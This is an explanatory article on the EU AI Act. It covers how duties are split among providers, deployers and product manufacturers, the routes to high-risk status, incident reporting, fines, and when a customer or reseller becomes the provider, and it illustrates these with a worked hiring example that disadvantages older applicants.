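# Who is accountable when AI fails: the EU AI Act's duties for providers and manufacturers, and the case law that may shift them

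## Regulation, liability and the roles in the AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages that now run to 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties, and some others, such as chatbots, carry transparency duties towards users. Most AI systems fall into the remaining group, which carries few or no duties.

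The Act is a safety law. It governs what companies do before and after they release an AI system, and it gives public authorities the power to check on them. Liability law, which is separate, older and partly national, determines who pays when a system hurts somebody.

### Safety rules and liability rules

Suppose a lift's doors rely on an AI system to detect people in the doorway. The system misses a passenger, and the doors break her wrist.

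A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, can investigate the company, fine it, and order it to fix the system or pull it from the market. The passenger receives none of the fine. To get compensation, she has to claim it from the maker of the lift, the developer of the AI system or the owner of the building, and if they refuse, a civil court decides under liability rules. The two processes are separate, so a company that escaped any fine may still owe damages. An authority can also act before anyone gets hurt, whereas a claimant must have suffered an injury or a loss.

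Liability rules come in two main forms. Under strict liability, the passenger has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless, so a maker can owe her money even if its engineers took reasonable care. The EU has had a strict liability law for defective products since 1985, Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), and Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) now replaces it.

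Under fault-based liability she also has to prove that the defendant broke a duty, carelessly or on purpose. Most of this law is national, so a French court and a German court may reach different results on the same facts. Fault is hard to prove with AI because, as the European Commission concedes, it is often impossible to find out why a system made a particular decision. A claimant who cannot reconstruct the error will struggle to show whose carelessness caused it. She cannot always avoid this problem by choosing strict liability, because product liability falls mainly on makers. If the building's owner ignored a warning that the door sensor needed recalibrating, her claim against the owner will usually rest on fault.

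The AI Act adds no third route to compensation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, reproduces the current Article 1(2), which lists the Act's contents: rules for putting AI systems on the market and using them, bans, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules, rules for general-purpose models, enforcement, and support for innovation. The list does not include compensation, though the Act does give individuals some other rights, such as a right under Article 86 to an explanation of certain decisions.

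The Act also does not displace existing liability law. Article 2(9) leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety untouched, and recital 9, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states explicitly that existing rights to compensation, including those under the 1985 Directive, remain fully applicable. The Act can still matter a good deal in a damages case, because a claimant may use a breach of it as evidence that a product was defective or that a company was careless. How much weight courts will give that evidence is mostly unsettled.

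### Providers, deployers and the rest

The Act assigns duties by role. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that the legislature took much of this scheme from EU product law, so the roles will look familiar to anyone who has sold toys or medical devices in Europe.

Suppose a Canadian firm develops software that sorts job applications and sells it in Europe under its own brand. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The Canadian firm is therefore the provider, even though it is outside the EU, and would be even if the product were free. A Dutch company that brings the software onto the EU market under the Canadian brand is the importer. A Belgian reseller further down the chain is a distributor, the term for anyone other than the provider or importer who makes the system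 available. A supermarket chain that screens its applicants with the software is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and for professional purposes. The applicants are "affected persons". The Act applies to them too, but they are not among the "operators", its term for the parties in the supply chain and those who use the systems.

The last operator of interest is the product manufacturer, which Article 3 does not define, although it defines the other roles. Article 2 covers manufacturers that put an AI system on the market together with their product and under their own name. This would include the lift maker above if it sold the door system as part of its lift. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) links the category to AI embedded in products, where a law aimed only at software companies would fail to cover someone with real control.

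One company can hold two roles. Suppose the supermarket chain replaces the Canadian software with a system written for it by a local software house, and runs that system under its own name in its own personnel department. The chain is still the deployer, but it is now also the provider, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, and a company that has a system developed counts the same as one that develops it. According to the preamble, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an operator with several roles owes the duties of all of them. The software house may well be neither provider nor deployer, even though it wrote all the code.

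Roles under the AI Act depend on whose name is on the system and who controls its use, and who wrote the code matters less than one might expect. The roles can also change after release, and the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out when a manufacturer, deployer or other party takes over as provider. They apply only under the Act. A court hearing a damages claim must apply liability law, which has its own categories, so the software house could be liable even if it has few duties under the AI Act.

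### Two routes to high-risk status

Most of the duties that matter in an accident apply only to high-risk systems. There are two ways for a system to become one.

The first route to high-risk status, under Article 6(1), is through product law. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including those on lifts, toys and medical devices. Under the 2024 text, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The lift's door system is a likely example. Annex I has two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply alongside the product law. For those in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and the sector's own rules set most of the requirements. In July 2026 the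 legislature moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

Much depends on what counts as a safety component, a term the same amendment tried to narrow. According to recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance or add convenience do not qualify. This seems to give providers considerable control over how their own systems are classified. But the amended definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, so a lift maker probably could not avoid the classification by marketing its door sensor as a convenience feature.

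The second route, under Article 6(2), depends on what the AI system is used for. Annex III lists areas in which AI can seriously harm people's lives even when no physical product is involved, such as recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The supermarket's CV-sorting software falls under recruitment. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in these areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems in an EU database, but Parliament and Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley, so there is still a public record when a provider uses the exemption.

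The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many different systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. A model and the system built on it are legally distinct. If a start-up builds a tax-advice app on another company's language model, the model company is the provider of the model and the start-up is the provider of the app. At least two companies may therefore be accountable if the app gives ruinous advice. The Act calls the start-up a "downstream provider". As the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur defines the term, it also covers a company that builds a system on its own model.

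### Which rules apply when

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 ("the Omnibus"), postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. As reasons for the postponement, the European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of technical standards, which providers need to show that they comply, and delays in setting up the national authorities and assessment bodies. The table shows the resulting timetable, as set out by Cooley, and adds the starting date of the 2024 Directive.

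| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the general-purpose model duties by the Commission's AI Office; transparency duties for new chatbots and similar systems |
| 9 December 2026 | The 2024 Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
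| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (16 months late) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (12 months late) |

As the last three rows show, the new product liability law begins before the AI Act's high-risk duties bind anyone. For almost a year, someone harmed by a recruitment or credit system will therefore be unable to point to a breach of those duties. For AI inside lifts or medical devices, the gap is nearly 20 months. The older safety laws for those products apply throughout, so a claimant will still have a standard to rely on, but not an AI-specific one.

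Some systems may stay outside the duties for longer. Cooley reads the transitional rules to mean that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling more units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This may help hardware makers more than software companies, which change their designs often.

### How a question reaches the Court of Justice

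National courts hear nearly all disputes about harm from AI in the EU. They apply EU law as well as their own, and courts in the 27 member states could easily interpret the same article differently. The preliminary reference procedure reduces this risk by letting a judge pause a case and ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what an EU rule means, if the judge needs the answer to decide the case. In many cases, one of the Court's advocates general publishes a non-binding opinion before the Court answers.

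The closing note of the CJEU's press release *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) explains that the national court decides the dispute itself, in line with the CJEU's ruling, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. An answer to a Bulgarian judge about the meaning of "high-risk" would therefore also bind a judge in Lisbon. Because the CJEU interprets EU law, it can say what "defective" means in the 2024 Directive, but it has no general authority over what counts as carelessness in national tort law.

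National courts of last instance must generally refer unresolved questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, while lower courts may choose whether to do so. The Portuguese airline Air Atlantis dismissed its staff in 1993, and in 2009 Portugal's Supreme Court ruled against a group of them without making a referral. The Court of Justice found in 2015 that the Supreme Court should have made one. In September 2026 it added that the 2009 decision looked like a serious enough breach to make Portugal liable, though a Portuguese court still has to confirm this. In a Romanian case decided the same day, the Court held that failure to refer is not enough by itself to make a state liable. The claimant must also show a breach of another EU rule that was meant to give rights to individuals.

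As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have interpreted any provision of the AI Act. The requests for it to do so have so far come from the Sofia District Court. In the first, Case C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel was suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected that an automated system had calculated them. The judge sent 17 questions, including whether Article 86 lets a court demand the company's source code (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). In July 2025 the same court sent another request in a dispute between the same parties. The Court of Justice dismissed it in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because the judge had supplied too little information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The second request may mean that the first had met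 difficulties, but Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, still treated the first as undecided in May 2026 and doubted that it could succeed on Article 86.

The other Bulgarian reference, C-245/25, bears more closely on high-risk classification. Two insurers are in dispute, and an expert witness prepared a report using software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The judge asks whether such software is high-risk under the Annex III entry on the administration of justice. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, argues that, read literally, the entry does not apply, because it covers systems for use by or on behalf of judicial authorities and an expert is not one. It also acknowledges the counterargument that, if the output ends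 up in the judgment, the risk of an opaque error is much the same whoever runs the program.

A case can involve AI without involving the AI Act. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) describes a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google as the first on generative AI to reach the Court, and that dispute concerns copyright. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) recommends that the Court reject the questions about training language models as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

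In C-245/25, the Bulgarian judge also asks whether a national court may seek an interpretation of provisions that are in force but do not yet apply. This matters in practice because the Court does not answer hypothetical questions. If the answer is no, national courts would have to wait until December 2027 to refer questions about the Annex III duties, and the Court usually takes more than a year to answer a reference.

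## What providers and deployers must do when a high-risk system fails

The AI Act splits the duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. These duties run from the first design work to the recall of a faulty system. The provider has more duties than the deployer and must meet most of them before the first sale.

### Before release

The provider's central duty is risk management. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise when customers use the system for its intended purpose. It also has to estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and revisit its analysis as data come in after release. The definition of such misuse that Osborne Clarke reproduces includes any use outside the intended purpose that may result from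 foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An example could be a recruiter who treats a rough ranking as a final decision.

Under Article 9(3), the provider must address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, so risks arising from a customer's understaffed personnel department fall largely outside the duty. Within those limits, the provider must design risks out as far as technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Some risk may remain if it is "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this, but for recruitment software it will usually be the provider, which assesses its own system before sale.

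The Act is also somewhat unclear on whether providers must act on the risks of misuse. They must estimate those risks, but the step that requires countermeasures refers only to risks from the intended use. However, Article 9(5) calls for reducing the risks evaluated under all of Article 9(2), which favours the view that providers must address misuse too.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, and perform consistently throughout its life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from its surroundings. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. For example, a ranking system that learned from its own shortlists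 could reinforce its past biases.

Article 15 sets no minimum figures for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in its provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, which earlier work had mostly neglected. Until technical standards supply figures, providers will largely set their own targets, and the accuracy a provider declares may be the firmest commitment anyone can hold it to.

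Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and bring the system to a safe halt. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The Act does not require two people for recruitment, so one person could oversee thousands of applicant rankings.

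The deployer learns about all this from the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the intended purpose, the declared accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the oversight measures and any necessary maintenance. How the system performs for specific groups of people and what input data it needs matter a good deal for discrimination, but the Act requires this information only "when appropriate", which gives providers some room to leave it out.

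### After release

The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 72* page states that deployers "may" provide this data or that it may come from other sources, but does not oblige deployers to supply it regularly. Under the Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

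According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. Because this duty depends on a breach, a harmful output from a system that meets every requirement does not trigger it. Under a separate paragraph, a provider whose system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

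Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report.

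The report goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. If that place is unclear, as it may be with online software, the Commission's draft guidance points to the deployer's business location, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

The provider must investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the draft guidance repeats this ban. The rule is meant to help regulators, but it could also help a claimant, since a quick software update might otherwise erase the best evidence of what went wrong.

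### What the deployer must do

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints the amended Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must inform its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and a deployer must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about them.

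The deployer must also monitor the system, based on the instructions. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the deployer instead.

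Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how human oversight will work and what they will do if the harm occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants would have to make the assessment, but a supermarket chain doing the same would not. Article 2(11) allows member states to set stricter rules for employers to protect workers.

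### A system that marks down older applicants

Suppose that in spring 2028, when the Annex III duties apply, the supermarket chain is screening job applicants with the Canadian firm's software. The software gives points for relevant experience, which it reads from each applicant's job history. The chain then shortens its application form to ask only about the past ten years. A 58-year-old who managed a shop until 2015 and then cared for a parent would have scored well on the old form. Now the software finds no relevant experience and ranks her near the bottom, even though nobody entered her age or changed the code.

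Suppose that before the change the chain shortlisted 36% of applicants over 50 and 40% of younger ones, and that the older group's rate then falls to 30%. A store with 40 older applicants a month would invite about 12 of them instead of 14. Its manager would be unlikely to notice, since the standard error of a rate based on 40 people is over seven percentage points. For 4,000 older applicants across the whole chain, the standard error is less than one point, so the fall would be clear, but only if someone pooled the stores' data and sorted them by age.

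The table shows what each company should have done.

| Stage | Canadian firm (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Foresee that customers change their forms, and test the software on shortened job histories (Article 9) | Train the overseers and give them enough time and authority (Article 26(2)) |
| Input data | State in the instructions that the software needs full job histories, and report its performance by age group (Article 13) | Check the new form against the instructions, and keep the data representative (Article 26(1) and (4)) |
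| Daily use | Make the software flag incomplete histories (Article 15), and collect results from customers (Article 72) | Monitor the rankings, and tell the provider about unusual results (Article 26(5)) |
| Discovery | Investigate, correct or disable the software, warn other customers and report any serious incident (Articles 20 and 73) | Suspend use, inform the provider and the authority, and keep the logs (Article 26(5) and (6)) |

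Even the reporting duty could be awkward here. A 2000 EU directive prohibits age discrimination in employment, including neutral practices that put older people at a particular disadvantage and that the employer cannot justify. Whether the incident is "serious" may therefore depend on whether the chain can justify its form, and the Canadian firm has 15 days to assess another company's recruitment policy. A cautious provider would probably file an incomplete report and leave the legal question for later.

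### When both companies comply

In a variation on these facts, the Canadian firm foresaw shortened forms. It tested the software on ten-year job histories, found a small difference between age groups and judged the remaining risk acceptable. In its instructions, the firm reports the difference and states that ten years of history are enough. The chain's new form meets that specification. The chain's overseers have been trained, and each month they review a sample of rejections, as the instructions recommend.

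But a large department store in the region closed in 2016, and an unusual number of the chain's older applicants got their retail experience there. That experience does not appear on the new form, so each rejection looks correct to the person reviewing it. The chain does not record applicants' ages, partly to avoid discriminating, and the results it shares with the Canadian firm look normal. After five months, a local advice centre notices the pattern. The chain suspends the software and both companies inform the authorities on time, but several hundred people have already missed out on an interview.

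An authority might still find a breach. It could decide that the form made the input data unrepresentative, or that a ten-year limit so obviously disadvantages older people that the provider should never have accepted the risk. Terms such as "reasonably foreseeable" give an authority plenty of room to judge with hindsight. But the duties mostly concern what a company must do and how carefully, so a company can meet them and still contribute to a discriminatory result.

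One problem is that the deployer's duties depend on instructions the provider writes. The chain must use and monitor the software according to those instructions and carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions do not mention shortlisting rates by age, the chain can argue that it had no reason to calculate them. This argument has limits, because the duties to keep input data representative and to suspend a risky system both require the chain to use its own judgement. However, the duty to suspend applies only once the chain has some sign of trouble.

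The provider cannot see how each customer uses the system. The Canadian firm does not know about the department store, and it may not know about the new form. The provider must keep the system's logs only when they are under its control. If the software runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can watch the inputs change, and a contract can oblige customers to share results. Neither will give the provider data that nobody records, such as the applicants' ages.

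Neither set of duties determines who compensates the rejected applicants. The applicants would have to seek compensation under discrimination law, product liability law or national tort law. A product liability claim would also depend on whether a skewed ranking counts as a defect.

### The dispute over human oversight

A reasonable argument for dividing the duties this way is that each company answers for what it can change. Only the Canadian firm can retrain the model, while the chain controls its own form and how many recruiters it hires. A law that made the provider responsible for every local use would push the provider to police its customers or refuse those it could not monitor.

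Teichmann makes a related argument in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, explaining the Act's controls through the principles of precaution and proportionality. Providers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art, but some residual harm remains. On that reading, the harm in the second version of the example is a consequence of allowing useful but imperfect systems onto the market, and does not show that the Act has failed. This seems right for safety regulation, but it leaves open why rejected applicants should bear the harm.

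Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, even though the bias arises at the deployer. Psychological research links it to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and the social environment, as well as to interface design, but the provider controls only the interface and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple matter of notification. A recruiter with 300 rankings to approve in a morning would then get a warning about automation bias but no extra time to review them.

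More warnings could also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider anxious to comply may encourage overseers to doubt the system too much. If overseers then reject accurate rankings, the employer and the applicants are harmed, even though the provider has met its duty.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the duties of providers and deployers together. Article 26(2) requires competent overseers with training and support, but does not mention automation bias. They think it plausible that this requirement means deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias, insofar as deployers control its causes. They also propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Both ideas would tie the legal duties more closely to the causes of automation bias, but no court has yet considered this interpretation of Article 26(2).

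It would be difficult in any case to prove that an overseer relied too heavily on the machine. One bad decision is rarely enough evidence, and rerunning the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect expert testimony to be the practical route. An expert could examine, for instance, the training material or time stamps that show how long the overseer spent on each decision.

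People may also disagree about whether the result was wrong. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a provider treats a system as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This fails the provider's test, but the employer may look at the candidates and still consider the process fair. EU discrimination law does not adopt the provider's threshold, and courts have so far relied more on context than on statistics. After the change, the supermarket's rates are also 30% and 40%, so the supermarket and the Canadian firm could have the same disagreement about age.

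Practitioners share some of these concerns. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one warns that too many people see human oversight as a cure-all. The practitioner adds that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they often cannot see how a model reached its result.

The Act places its duties on companies, so an individual recruiter who approves a bad ranking does not become the deployer. An employer that gives its overseers no time or authority may itself breach Article 26(2). In practice, the employer can still blame the recruiter, and the provider can argue that a human made the final decision.

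The example suggests that automation bias is only part of the problem. In the second version, even an alert, sceptical recruiter would have missed the error, because the form left out the relevant experience. Comparing shortlisting rates by age group would have revealed it. EU privacy law does not treat age as a specially protected category of data, so the chain could probably have collected it for this purpose, with suitable safeguards. For this kind of failure, a clear duty to measure outcomes would have helped more than another warning about over-reliance.

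### Complaints, explanations and fines

The rejected 58-year-old can complain to the market surveillance authority, and so can the advice centre. Article 85, as amended and reprinted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, gives this right to any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or a payment. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page states the legislature's premise that EU and national law already provide effective remedies.

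Where the complaint goes depends on the software. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only cases that the AI Office alone has the power to handle. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, these concern AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same provider, with some exceptions, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. A ranking tool built into LinkedIn would probably qualify. A complaint about the Canadian firm's product would go to a national authority unless the firm had built it on its own general-purpose model. The tool does not accept anonymous complaints, which may deter people who still hope to work for the employer.

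She can also ask the chain for an explanation. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision when a decision about them is based on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The chain could probably tell her that the software ranked her low for lack of recent experience. That would be useful, but it would not reveal that the same thing had happened to hundreds of other people over 50.

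The right also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that its practical impact may be limited because the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already contains an equivalent right. The applicant makes the request to the deployer and has no matching right against the Canadian firm, which is more likely to know why the model weighs experience as it does.

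Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties under Article 16, or a deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended the lower ceiling to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, this reduced the maximum fine from €15 million under the 2024 text to €3 million.

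The list of breaches that carry this ceiling covers Articles 9, 13, 14, 15 and 20, because Article 16 refers to them, but omits Articles 27 and 86. It also omits Articles 72 and 73, though an authority may be able to fine a provider under the requirement that its quality management system include procedures for monitoring and incident reporting. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, but the amounts for the omitted articles may differ between countries. Each state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so the city council that ranks applicants might escape a fine that a supermarket would have to pay.

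When an authority sets a fine, it considers the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, whether the company was negligent and what it did to reduce the harm. A chain that invited the rejected applicants back, or compensated them, might receive a smaller fine, but Article 99 gives the applicants no right to demand either remedy.

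## How a manufacturer or deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a reseller, a customer or the maker of a larger product can become the provider of a high-risk system. That company then has all the provider's duties under Article 16, from risk management to recalls. The legislature rewrote parts of Article 25 in July 2026, and the European Commission marks the changes in its published text.

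### Three ways to take over as provider

The simplest way for a company to become the provider is to put its own name on a high-risk system. A Belgian reseller that sells the Canadian firm's recruitment software under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it never changes the code. The two companies may allocate the duties differently by contract, so the reseller could pay the Canadian firm to go on testing the software. If the reseller rebranded a program that books meeting rooms, it would not take on the high-risk duties, because this rule covers only systems that are already high-risk. It is less clear whether the supermarket chain becomes the provider if it shows the software on its careers page under its own logo. Applicants may well think the software belongs to the chain, but Article 25 does not specify whether a logo around a system counts as a name on it.

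A company also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The change must be one that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the check before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

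*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer much like the supermarket chain. The retailer buys software that the vendor has assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. It then uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that rates applicants' video recordings. Unless the vendor's assessment anticipated these changes, the retailer has probably become the provider. Schnurr, an information systems professor, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

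If the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, the case is much harder to decide. The code and the training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. Schnurr leaves this case open, along with routine retraining on the past year's applications. The answer should depend on what the vendor assessed. If the vendor tested the full range of settings, it has foreseen the change, so the retailer remains a deployer. If the vendor tested only the default settings, the retailer has a weaker claim to remain one.

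Vendors therefore make a commercial choice about how broadly to assess a product. A broad assessment costs more but lets customers adapt the product freely. If the assessment is narrow, the customer has to do the reassessment and sometimes becomes the provider.

The shortened application form that made the supermarket's software score older applicants lower would probably not be a substantial modification, because the chain changed only the software's input. It remained a deployer, with a duty to keep the input data representative.

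The Act takes its concept of substantial modification from older product law, and the Commission's *Blue Guide* gives criteria for it. Under Schnurr's rule of thumb, which condenses these criteria, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must have the system assessed again, but does not have to repeat tests on unaffected parts.

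The third trigger applies to systems that were not originally high-risk. Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt template that feeds it a job description and a batch of CVs to get a ranked shortlist. The company has not altered the underlying model, but it has given the system a purpose listed in Annex III, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

Now suppose the company licenses the same chat system as an office assistant for all its employees. Recruiters still rank the applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. The same doubt arises when lecturers use a chatbot to draft exam questions and sample answers but grade by hand. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers and universities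 into providers.

Part of the difficulty is that one act can fit two legal descriptions. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot, this could count as misuse of someone else's system, which leaves the employer a deployer, or as the employer changing the system's purpose through its staff, which makes the employer a provider. It would be sensible to distinguish between a company that organised the use, for instance with a template or an instruction to staff, and one that merely failed to stop it, but Article 25 does not make this distinction.

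### When the developer is already the high-risk provider

A customer can trigger the change-of-purpose rule only if the system was not already high-risk, which depends largely on how its developer describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the developer presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system is then high-risk from the start. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples or advertising promote it.

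On this reading, a chatbot developer whose website shows a recruiter using the product to sort CVs would itself owe the high-risk duties. An employer that used the chatbot as advertised would be a deployer, unless it had built a new system. This approach prevents developers from seeking business customers while leaving those customers all the regulatory work. It also seems to cover a great many chatbots, since most can sort CVs and few companies describe their chatbots' limits consistently across their marketing.

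The guidelines are not binding. The consultation on the draft ended on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and in its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* it promised others on substantial modification during 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a final version of any of these.

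### AI sold inside another product

A product manufacturer can become the provider of a high-risk AI system without rebranding or modifying anything. Article 25(3) covers systems that are safety components of products listed under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts or medical devices. The manufacturer is the provider if the system is placed on the market together with the product under the manufacturer's name, or is put into service under that name after the product is already on the market.

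If the lift maker buys its AI door system from a sensor company and sells it as part of the lift, the lift maker is the provider, even though the sensor company trained the model and may be the only one that understands it. The lift maker is also the provider if it installs the door system under its own name in lifts it sold ten years ago. But if the building's owner buys the system from the sensor company, under that company's brand, and has it fitted to an old lift, the sensor company is the provider.

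This gives the authorities one company to deal with for the whole product, the lift maker, which already has to show that the lift is safe. But the lift maker must now vouch for software it may not be able to inspect, so it relies heavily on what the sensor company tells it. The rule no longer covers machinery, which is now in Section B.

### What the first provider still owes

When a reseller or customer becomes the provider under one of the three triggers, the first provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". The Canadian firm would lose that role for the version the Belgian reseller rebranded but keep it for the copies it sells under its own name.

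The first provider still has to cooperate closely with the new one and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider needs to comply. In June 2026, Schnurr criticised the article for leaving the extent of this help undetermined. The July amendment fills part of the gap. According to the text published by the European Commission, the help must include, where relevant:

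- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

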